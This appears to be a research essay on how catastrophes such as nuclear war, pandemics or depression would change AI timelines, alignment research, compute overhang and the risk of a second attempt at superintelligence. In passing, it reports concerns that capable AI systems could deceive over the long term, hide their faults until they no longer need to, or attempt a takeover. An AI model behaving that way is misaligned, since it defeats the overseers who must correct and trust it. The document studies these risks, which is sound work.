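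| Collapse that kills 90% or more | Print and film survive; digital copies last only where computers keep running | Lost unless some region keeps its computers running | Mostly lost for chipmaking and the largest AI models |

The last column depends on how many people share a skill. Suppose 50 people know how to do something and a pandemic kills at random. If half of humanity died, about 25 would survive and could train others. If 90% died, about five would be left, perhaps on different continents and with more urgent things to do. If 99% died, there would be a 60% chance that none survived. A nuclear war could wipe out the skill at a much lower death toll if all 50 people worked in the same city, because it does not kill at random.

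Whether digital files survive depends less on the death toll than on how long the power stays off and whether it fails everywhere. More knowledge of AI might survive a pandemic that killed 90% of people but left one region with a working grid than a war that killed far fewer but left no country able to run or replace its computers for a generation.

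## How forecasts of advanced AI allow for war, pandemic and depression

Most published AI timelines assume that no catastrophe comes first. This is a reasonable modeling assumption, since people who study AI trends have no special knowledge of wars or epidemics. But anyone who reads such a timeline as an unconditional prediction will expect advanced AI a little too early, and the error could be large if the predicted date is decades away.

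### What the leading forecasts leave out

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their scenario *AI 2027* in the year they then considered most likely for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In it, China's leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but only because America has more compute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that a war could easily start for reasons unrelated to AI, and that forecasters who leave out this possibility should say so.

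The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), allows progress to slow as companies run short of chips, investment or energy. The forecasters then adjusted its dates using their own judgment. Eli Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. That 6% had to cover both technical obstacles and catastrophes, so he gave neither much chance of delaying AGI that long.

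In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stated explicitly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". They admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supporting documents had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite.

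The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues excludes only a *deliberate* slowdown. Read literally, it therefore includes the risk of a pandemic, though this risk makes very little difference for a date as close as 2027.

### An explicit estimate from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assigned probabilities to war, pandemic and depression in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they wrote for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. They split its arrival into ten steps, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the estimates.

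| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
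| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The estimated 30% chance of derailment by war is the product of a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly from the risk of a war over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond that year.

For pandemics, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a published estimate that an outbreak as bad as the 1918 influenza has about a 1% chance each year, or 18% over 20 years. Many such outbreaks would come too late or be too well contained to matter, so they allowed a 5% chance of a critical delay from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones. For depressions, they counted one that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which implies a 10% chance in 20 years, and guessed that half of all depressions would cause no critical delay.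 As evidence that the Great Depression slowed technology, they cite American patent applications, which fell by over 40% and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Patents are a rough measure, though, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the 1930s.

The chance of avoiding war, pandemic and depression is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%. Removing these three risks from the calculation raises the estimated probability of advanced AI only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

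The effect looks tiny only because the other seven steps are so unlikely. If the five technical steps were certain, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be 63% without the three catastrophes and 38% with them. So the catastrophes would matter a lot to someone who shared this view of war and disease but was more optimistic about the technology.

There is now good reason to be more optimistic than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were. They gave the lowest odds to running costs falling far enough, partly because they expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score now falls 100-fold in less than two years, according to Roodman and Bye's figures, mostly because of better software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected businesses to take years to make full use of AI, and doubted that early systems would speed up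 technology dramatically. By August 2026, AI had doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies, according to Kokotajlo's median estimate in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic's revenue had also been growing about tenfold a year for several years.

The benchmark prices are for systems that fall short of AGI, so they do not show what AGI would cost to run. The steps for robots and for building enough chips and power plants are also unsettled. But the 0.4% estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The estimates for the three catastrophes are based on separate evidence and could still be about right.

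### Objections to the estimate

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain steps gives a low number for almost any subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and replied that each of their probabilities already assumes success in the earlier steps. One critic was unconvinced because better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots look like parts of a single trend. If so, a world that achieved the first would have a much higher chance of achieving the rest than the figures in the table.

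The three catastrophes may also be correlated, since a great war could cause a depression. In the extreme case, where pandemics and depressions derailed AI only when a war had already done so, the chance that none of the three derailed it would be 70%. The total probability would still be only about 0.5%.

The figure for war depends heavily on chip production being concentrated in Taiwan, but the fifth step assumes that the world has already expanded production massively. Much of that expansion would presumably be elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that they might have relied too much on the current location of production. TSMC's new American fabs strengthen this objection for the 2030s, though less so for the next year or two.

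The treatment of timing is also confused. The figures are supposed to measure how often a catastrophe would stop a world otherwise on course for AGI, so a war in 2025 counts as much as one in 2040. But one reason for choosing a figure as high as 40% was that rivals might attack a country close to AGI, a danger that would exist only once AGI was near.

Finally, the estimate includes shocks that slow AI but none that speed it up. The same critic proposed three that could speed it up: an international race, an investment boom, and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on course for 2043, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. The critic admitted that these totals are too high if AI would otherwise be decades late, because a boom could hardly make up so much time. The criticism is still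 fair in the case of war, which could either slow AI or speed it up. A government that came to see AI as a weapon might fund it as the American government funded electronics in the 1940s.

### Why a near date leaves less room for catastrophe

If the chance of a derailing catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

At 1% a year, the risk is 18% over 20 years and 5% over five. The right value of p depends on what counts as derailing. The table uses three values that follow from forecasts in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

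| Event | Chance per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 0.07% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Pandemic as bad as 1918 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| War, pandemic or depression that derails AI | 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |

The first row comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which about 30 skilled forecasters and experts gave a median chance of 2% by 2050. The third row is the combined 40% spread evenly over 20 years. Its figure is far higher mainly because it includes a war over Taiwan, which could delay AI for years without being a global catastrophe.

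Questions about such a war have drawn much higher probabilities. In May 2023, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and 40% by 2035. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the prediction market Manifold later put the chance at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, apparently without counting blockades. The post describes 22% as a bit high and discloses a bet against it. These numbers are rough. Metaculus users also gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 but only a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050. Different definitions could explain that gap, but anyone choosing a value for p must decide which question matters for AI.

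Many forecasters now expect advanced AI very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) rounds up their views in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reporting that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, though there are also many sceptics. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2031, allowing for a 5% risk of a derailing catastrophe lowers that to about 47.5%, which barely changes the median date.

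Someone who expects advanced AI much later has to allow for a greater chance that a catastrophe comes first. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one before 2116 is about 60%.

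Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to cut the derailment figures substantially. Yet their own figures are lower for 2100 than for 2043, although there is more time for something to go wrong. This is because development could be delayed by several decades and still produce AGI by 2100. Only a lasting inability to build it, or a lasting loss of interest in it, would count as derailment. They put the combined chance of these at about 16%, which is in effect a guess at how likely a reset or a permanently slower trend is.

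### Whether approaching AI makes war more likely

The formula uses the same risk for every year, but the last years before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argues that automating research would advance military technology so quickly that today's reasons for keeping the peace might no longer hold.

His argument draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight even though war leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. One reason is that they cannot make believable promises. A country about to gain a decisive lead may promise not to use it, but nobody could punish it later for breaking its word, so a rival might prefer to fight while it still can. Secrecy adds to the danger because each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. Leaders would also have to decide quickly in a situation nobody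 had faced before, and some might hope that AI would let them rule without public support.

Much of this depends on whether AI could make a nuclear power defenceless. An article in Lawfare warns that AGI might disable a country's arsenal and so end the threat of retaliation that has deterred nuclear attack. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers reply that an attacker would need to be almost certain of success, which remains extremely hard even with better technology. That difficulty makes a confident first strike less likely, but it is less reassuring about a country that attacks because it wrongly fears being struck first.

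Cotton-Barratt gives no figure for the risk. Suppose that the yearly chance of a derailing catastrophe is normally 1% but rises to 5% in each of the last two years before superintelligence (both figures are invented). The total risk would be 12% if superintelligence were five years away and 25% if it were 20 years away, compared with 5% and 18% at a constant 1%. An earlier arrival removes years of ordinary risk but none of the extra risk in the last two years, so forecasters who expect superintelligence soon have less reason to ignore war than a constant yearly risk implies.

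### Guesses about the length of a war's delay

Opinions on how long a nuclear war would delay AI range from hardly any time to decades, and all of them are guesses not based on a model.

Cotton-Barratt thinks a nuclear war would probably leave most people alive and set the economy back a long way without destroying most technology. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, so they would have more reason to rush towards powerful AI and take less care. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a delay of many years. They stress that AI researchers are concentrated around San Francisco and London, and that losing thousands of them could set progress back by years even if the chips survived. They still give a 30% chance that a great-power nuclear war would not delay transformative AGI past 2043.

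In an online discussion of whether anything could slow AI down, one participant thought a nuclear war would delay it by "mere decades". Another replied that a war between superpowers would make little difference if many developed countries survived, and might speed AI up because governments would want it for protection.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because people have different wars in mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that moving chip production to other fabs would take years, so a very short delay is plausible only if most fabs and data centres survive. The delay could plausibly last decades if the war also destroys the makers of lithography machines and kills their engineers.

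Even a conventional war could cause a long delay. One commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argued that a halt in trade between China and the United States could severely hold back AI in both countries. Another asked the AI Futures Project to revise its compute forecast for a world where the United States had lost its supply from Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasting questions about how likely a war or pandemic is, but not about how many years either would delay AI.

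## Whether a delay would give alignment research useful time

If a war or pandemic delayed superintelligence by ten years, alignment researchers would have ten more years to find a solution. But the catastrophe would affect them too, and they might get little done. The best-known argument that slower progress favours safety is about economic growth, but much of its reasoning also applies to catastrophes.

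### Yudkowsky's argument about growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether a world growing 1% a year would be safer than one growing 4%. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, an institute that studies the risk from superintelligence. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, his name for AI whose goals are good for people. He thought slower growth was probably better, for these reasons:

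1. The future depends mostly on whether somebody builds safe superintelligence before anybody builds an unsafe one.
2. Safe AI needs a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without its goals changing. That takes a long series of insights, each building on the one before, so extra researchers cannot speed it up much.
3. Unsafe AI needs less understanding. Developers can put it together from many pieces, and different teams can work on the pieces at the same time.
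4. Unsafe AI also gains more from raw computing power.
5. Growth adds researchers and computers to both efforts, but it helps the unsafe one more.

Suppose safe AI takes 30 insights in a row, each requiring a year, and unsafe AI takes 3,000 person-years of work that can be split among any number of people. With 100 people working on unsafe AI, both are ready after 30 years. With 200, unsafe AI is ready after 15 years, when safe AI is half finished.

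Yudkowsky expected the objection that economic growth would also fund safety research, and he answered that it would fund the rest of AI research too. He wished that unsafe AI were due in 2055 rather than 2035, but he did not propose slowing the economy, which he thought would be risky and achieve little. He asked instead whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up growth. He also said that war seems different from poverty in many respects, so he would not necessarily extend the argument to a catastrophe.

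Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, gave a numerical example. Unsafe AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while safe AI needs 2,000 and gets one. Without growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then. In this example, slower growth helps only by allowing more time for something else that might shift effort towards safety. Yudkowsky's main candidate was the social movement concerned with such risks, which was growing faster than the economy, but a catastrophe could easily stop that movement as well.

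### Objections to the argument

The researcher Katja Grace accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's assumptions but thought economic growth would have the opposite effect from the one he described. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise do side by side, which suits work that depends on a long chain of insights. Her point seems even stronger after a catastrophe. If survivors spent half their time finding food and fuel, a problem that takes one person 20 years of full-time work would take 40. Many researchers would retire or die before finishing, and their successors would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

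A simpler objection is that slowing everything equally only delays the outcome. In the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, mwengler argued that safe AI must come before unsafe AI, and that a slower economy changes the order only if it changes the share of work going to each. Tyrrell McAllister added that in the extreme case both kinds of research would stop and later resume where they had left off.

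Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, objected that the argument needs too many doubtful premises. He counted five:

- The future depends mainly on whether advanced AI is safe.
- Advanced AI will arrive fairly soon.
- Its safety depends mainly on a theory of stable goals.
- The theory is hard mainly because its steps must come one after another.
- Growth today noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

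He gave each of the five premises at most a 50% chance and put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. A critic later made a similar complaint about Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps. Yudkowsky thought the second premise was irrelevant and the third and fourth were really one. The probabilities he gave for the rest multiply to between a half and two thirds.

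The second premise is stronger than it was in 2013, because many forecasters now expect advanced AI within a few years. The third looks weaker, because developers have made a lot of progress on today's models by experiment, without a general theory of stable goals. Christiano also thought a small change in growth would have a negligible effect through this route. That part of his objection does not apply to a catastrophe, which could delay AI by years. But he believed growth does far more good by reducing the risk of war, and war is one of the catastrophes that could cause such a delay.

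Slower economic growth may not slow AI. A commenter called Kawoomba gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would hurt both economies but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the economy that other influences could easily outweigh growth. War seems to have sped up American electronics research in the 1940s.

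Several people feared that a poorer world would take more risks. Eli Tyre wanted AGI to arrive when trust was high and scarcity was low, and worried that very slow growth would make society more bitter and cutthroat. Christiano expected leaders who were trying to win a war or prevent a collapse to accept AI that was less safe. Nobody in the discussion tested these judgements about how people behave under pressure.

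*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to argue that faster progress in every sector lowers the total risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, even if it raises the yearly risk at first. This is because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology, and because richer societies will give up more for safety. A global catastrophe would reverse both effects. However, the effect of wealth on safety depends on governments choosing good policies, and the result would not apply to a shock that slowed only the dangerous technologies.

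### What a delay has to achieve

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting as owencb, argued that the most important factor is how strongly AI research and safety research each respond to growth. The same comparison determines whether a catastrophe would help, because a delay is useful only if alignment advances relative to AI capability while it lasts.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 superintelligence needs three more years of capability research at the normal pace, and alignment needs nine. If capability research then runs at a fraction c of its normal pace and alignment research at a fraction a, the share of the alignment work finished when superintelligence arrives is

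(a/c) × (3/9).

Without a catastrophe, a and c are both 1, so only a third of the work is finished in time. The table compares this with two kinds of shock, each lasting ten years. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Superintelligence arrives | Alignment work finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 2030 | One third |
| Both kinds of research stop completely | 2040 | One third |
| Only chip supply stops: capability at a third of its pace, alignment at full pace | 2036 | All |
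| Only chip supply stops: capability at a third, alignment at half | 2036 | Half |
| Only chip supply stops: both at a third | 2036 | One third |
| Only chip supply stops: capability at a third, alignment at a sixth | 2036 | One sixth |

The longest delay, in which everything stops until 2037, gives alignment research no extra time because that research stops too. The shorter delay, from a chip shortage, could give researchers enough time to solve the alignment problem or could make matters worse, depending on how well their work continues during the shortage.

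Capability research continues in the chip shortage because developers can improve their algorithms on existing machines, but how fast is uncertain. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's latest scenario, one participant feared that researchers would find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the second participant is right, a chip shortage would greatly slow capability research, and alignment researchers could benefit even if they worked well below their usual pace.

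Yudkowsky's remarks also favour a chip shortage over a general slump. When asked about a world where computing improved only 4 or 5% a year, he said it would have a much better chance of survival. Its first advanced AI would run on weaker hardware and need better algorithms, which would leave more time for understanding. But he was imagining decades of slow improvement in peacetime, not a halt followed by recovery.

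A chip shortage could also make AI harder to align. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* suggests that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than changing the software. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in words people can read. Developers short of chips would have a stronger incentive to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can follow. In the example, alignment might then require more than nine years of work.

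### Whether alignment research could continue

Yudkowsky assumed that safety research needs time and insight more than computing power. But much alignment research now consists of experiments on AI models. Researchers read the reasoning that models write out before answering, look for ways around models' safeguards, and deliberately train misaligned models to see how they behave. These experiments require working data centres and often access to the most capable systems.

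Some of the most detailed plans also expect AI systems to do most of the alignment research. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. He thought a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers as capable as people and thinking 100 times as fast. A world that had lost most of its chips could not run nearly that many AI researchers.

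If a war stopped chip production but spared the data centres, researchers would still have today's models. They might study them more thoroughly, since better models would not replace them within months. But today's models may not have the faults that matter most. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that systems might become less aligned as they improve because they would act more independently, be better at long-term deception and meet more situations unlike those in their training. Kokotajlo adds that a capable system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, and that developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat part of the work.

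Alignment may need a long chain of insights, as Yudkowsky thought, but some of them might come only from studying models that do not exist yet. If so, researchers could not finish the work during a halt, however long it lasted.

Theoretical research is the main exception. One participant in the forum discussion said that compute is practically useless to MIRI and to independent researchers such as Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth, and will be for decades. A chip shortage would barely affect them, and they could work through a power cut with pen and paper. If their approach is right, the case for a delay is much stronger. But few people work this way, so a catastrophe that killed at random could kill most of the experts on a particular idea.

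Many alignment researchers work at the leading AI companies or live near them, so a nuclear war that hit San Francisco and London would kill alignment researchers as well as people building more capable AI. Losing their best people did lasting damage to German science departments, and alignment is a younger and smaller field than physics was in 1933.

After a catastrophe, funding would probably fall faster for alignment research than for capability research. Cotton-Barratt suspected that prosperous societies put proportionally more people into work that is a luxury in the short term, such as AI safety, though he called this only an inclination that needed more investigation. Capability research more often pays for itself quickly, so the same reasoning implies that a depression would hit safety research harder, because investors and governments would keep the projects that earned money or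 won wars. But safety work can also be profitable if customers refuse to buy unreliable AI.

Attention to alignment might also decline. Another commenter, Yosarian2, noted that economic stress makes people focus on short-term survival. Politicians dealing with famine or refugees would have little time for a problem that might be decades away, although a disaster caused by AI could make them pay more attention to it.

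### Overhang when the hardware returns

AI progress might also be unusually fast after a catastrophe that left knowledge or compute unused. This is most likely where technical knowledge survives and hardware quickly becomes available again.

Forethought describes the danger of a planned pause in which companies keep building data centres but are not allowed to use them to develop superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the pause broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

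A catastrophe would usually leave fewer chips than before. By the same estimate, an intelligence explosion on a tenth of today's compute would be five times slower. The overhang would come mainly from ideas or from surviving machines that had stood idle.

Suppose a pandemic leaves data centres without staff for five years, while the surviving researchers think of improvements that would double training efficiency every year (an invented rate). When the data centres reopen, developers can combine all the improvements and train models 32 times as efficiently. They would go through years' worth of development in a few months, leaving alignment researchers less time to study each stage. The jump would be smaller if most algorithmic ideas depend on large experiments, because researchers could not have found them while the machines were off.

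A fast catch-up in capability research could leave alignment further behind than if there had been no catastrophe. In the earlier example, both kinds of research stop until 2037. If capability research then runs at twice its old pace and alignment research at its normal pace, superintelligence arrives in the middle of 2038, with a sixth of the alignment work finished. Alignment researchers would have to work at 15% or more of their normal pace during the ten-year halt to finish the third they would have finished without a catastrophe.

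A world depression probably carries the greatest risk that AI development would catch up rapidly after the delay, since the chips, fabs and engineers would all survive and investors could return suddenly. A nuclear war that destroyed the fabs would leave developers waiting much longer for hardware. They might still progress faster than they did the first time, because they would already know which methods work. A collapse that destroyed most technical knowledge would at first leave little basis for rapid catch-up.

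### A deliberate slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out "Plan A", a proposal to delay superintelligence without a catastrophe. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments agree to put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They locate nearly all existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and let each other's inspectors into the data centres. Both countries limit how capable AI may become and raise the limit together.

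Under Plan A, existing companies keep training and selling AI throughout. In the mid-2030s development pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and very large numbers of these systems work on alignment under close supervision. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion summarised the purpose as slowing AI only to the extent that this lets alignment research get ahead. A delay caused by a catastrophe would have to meet the same condition, but Plan A is meant to meet it by holding back capability directly while giving alignment researchers more people, money and compute. As Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look*, a delay would also give society more time to prepare.

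Plan A could easily fail. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen. He doubts that people will solve the alignment problem in time. To limit the overhang, the plan requires the two countries to destroy the newer data centres if the agreement breaks down. Forethought doubts that they would, because much of the economy would by then depend on those data centres.

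A deliberate slowdown cannot safely last forever. Alexander points out that the New START arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that hid 1.5% of its own compute from inspectors could start an intelligence explosion after a little over a decade. A longer delay also raises the chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic before it ends, and such a catastrophe could itself end Plan A.

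Unlike Plan A, a catastrophe would have no mechanism for favouring alignment. Nobody would be limiting capabilities, so any group with working chips could advance as fast as it liked, and no inspectors would be there to reassure its rivals. The delay would end when hardware and funding recovered, whether or not alignment was solved, whereas Plan A's pause can continue until it is solved, as long as governments keep to the agreement. A regional war that stopped chip production but spared the laboratories would be the catastrophe most like a deliberate slowdown, but even then the countries at war would have strong reasons to rush AI development.

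A delay caused by a catastrophe would also involve far more death and suffering than a planned one. A nuclear war or pandemic that killed between a tenth and a half of humanity would leave roughly 800 million to 4 billion people dead. The lower figure is about ten times the number who died in the Second World War. Many survivors would be injured, hungry or homeless, and most would have lost people they loved. A collapse that killed 90% would leave more than 7 billion dead. Neither Yudkowsky nor the AI Futures Project proposes gaining time this way, and Plan A is intended to gain ten years without killing anyone.

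## Whether a second attempt at advanced AI would be safer

A catastrophe could also happen after people have built superintelligence and survived its arrival. If the catastrophe destroyed the technology, a later civilisation would have to develop superintelligence again, and might not survive its arrival the second time. MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

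### MacAskill's model

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as a takeover by misaligned AI might. MacAskill's model uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first run, humanity's current attempt to develop superintelligence safely.
- q is the chance that, if the first run succeeds, a catastrophic setback follows.
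- p₂ is the chance of an existential catastrophe in the second run, after survivors have rebuilt.

Humanity can fail in two ways. The first run can end in an existential catastrophe, which has probability p. Or humanity can survive the first run (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and fail in the second run (p₂). The total risk is therefore

P = p + (1 − p) × q × p₂.

In one of MacAskill's examples, the illustrative values are 5% for p, 10% for q and 20% for p₂. The second run then adds 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1.9 percentage points, which is nearly 40% of the original risk and brings the total to 6.9%.

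Counting the risk from a second attempt at AGI makes the largest difference for dangers that would rarely kill everyone. Toby Ord has put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over a century. If there were a 5% chance that nuclear war caused a catastrophic setback after AGI, and the second attempt carried a 10% existential risk, that would add another 0.5 percentage points to the risk from nuclear war.

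MacAskill originally defined the first run as lasting until the world had stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. One reader objected that a world that secure would be unlikely to suffer a setback. MacAskill agreed that the first run should end earlier, once people have solved alignment even for superintelligence.

Setbacks could also happen more than once. Suppose every run has the same p and q, and let E be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe. After a setback, humanity is back where it started and faces the same E again, so

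E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

The expected number of runs is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q). The table shows the results when each run carries a 10% risk.

| Chance of a setback after a successful run | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with repeated setbacks | Expected number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 18.1% | 52.6% | 5.3 |

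Repeated setbacks matter little unless each one is quite likely. Suppose the risk in each run (p) and the chance of a setback that leads to another run (q) are both 10%. Lowering p by one percentage point then reduces the eventual risk about ten times as much as lowering q by the same amount, because p applies in every run, while q only adds runs.

### A catastrophe before AGI

A catastrophe that comes before AGI replaces the first attempt instead of adding another. If s is the chance of such a catastrophe and survivors always rebuild, the risk from AI is

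(1 − s) × p + s × p₂.

The catastrophe lowers this risk only if the later attempt is safer than the one it replaces. With MacAskill's figures, it would raise the risk from 5% to 20%.

If the figures were reversed, so that the first attempt carried a 20% risk and the later one 5%, a catastrophe before AGI would reduce the risk from AI by 15 points. A setback after AGI would still increase the risk, because humanity would have survived the more dangerous attempt and would then have to face another. At a q of 10%, the increase would be 0.4 points.

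These calculations cover only the risk from AI. They leave out deaths from the catastrophe itself, the chance that it kills everyone, and the chance that another disaster strikes before the later attempt.

### Whether surviving once is evidence of safety

The most important objection to the model concerns p₂. If the risk in each run is independent, surviving the first doesn't make the second safer. But alignment may simply be easy or hard, in which case most of the risk reflects our uncertainty about which it is. One reader compared the first case to tossing a fair coin and the second to tossing a coin with either two heads or two tails, which will always land the way it landed the first time.

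Most people's beliefs probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is the same in every run and is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, so the risk in the first run is 10%. In 100 worlds that match these beliefs, all 50 safe worlds and 40 of the 50 dangerous ones would survive the first run. If all 90 survivors then had a second run, eight of the 40 dangerous worlds would fail. The risk in the second run would therefore be eight in 90, or about 9%, slightly lower than in the first.

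If the forecaster instead thinks the risk must be either 0% or 100%, every world that survives the first run is safe, and the second run carries no risk at all. In general, if the forecaster's average estimate of the risk is μ and the variance of the possible values is σ², then

p₂ = μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

So surviving once is more reassuring when the possible values are more widely spread. In every row of the next table, the risk in the first run is 10%, and the last column is based on an assumed 10% chance of a setback.

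| Belief about the risk in each run | Risk in the second run | Added to total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Equal odds of 0% and 20% | 8.9% | 0.8 points |
| 80% chance of 0%, 20% chance of 50% | 5.6% | 0.5 points |
| 90% chance of 0%, 10% chance of 100% | 0% | None |

MacAskill accepted the objection but replied that it also applies to alignment research today, which cannot change the outcome if alignment is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Another reader answered that a world where alignment is certain to succeed is still worth attention, because other catastrophes would then be the main threat to a good future. Engineered pandemics are probably more a matter of chance than alignment is, so surviving them once is weaker evidence of safety.

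The calculation also assumes that the second run resembles the first. Survivors might build AI differently, and the first success might have depended on luck, such as models that happened to be unusually easy to align. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty and warns of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of AI risk. That warning seems to apply here, because people could choose the same value for p₂ while holding very different beliefs about why the first run went well.

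This reassurance does not apply if the catastrophe comes before AGI, because nobody would yet have aligned a superintelligence and survivors would have no success to learn from. Any case for a safer later attempt would then have to rest on changes in society or in what people know.

### What survivors would learn

Putz thinks survivors of a setback after AGI would realise early on that the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI. That warning, which today's developers lack, would change the politics of AI and plausibly make the problem easier the second time.

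A collapse would be most useful as a warning if AI had caused it. MacAskill's possible causes of collapse include a failed AI takeover, in which people stop the machines but the fighting wrecks the electricity grid or leads to nuclear war. Survivors would then have good reason to be careful with AI, whereas survivors of a pandemic might become careful about biology and learn nothing about AI. One participant in another discussion thought people would be more likely to turn against dangerous technology after something that looked like an accident than after a nuclear war.

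A warning can also lose its effect over time. MacAskill doubts that the 1918 influenza left the world better prepared for COVID-19, let alone that the sixth-century plagues did. A reader disagreed, pointing to how quickly researchers developed vaccines in 2020. Even if the reader is right, researchers and health agencies had worked continuously between those pandemics, whereas nobody would do equivalent work on AI during centuries without computers.

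Technical knowledge that survived a catastrophe could make a second attempt at advanced AI safer or more dangerous. One reader argued that the total amount lost matters less than the balance between surviving knowledge of alignment and of capabilities. Survivors would be in the worst position if they knew how to build powerful AI but had lost what was known about controlling it, which could easily happen because far fewer people work on alignment. But the same reader wondered whether surviving knowledge of capabilities might help, since it would let researchers start experimenting on capable models sooner.

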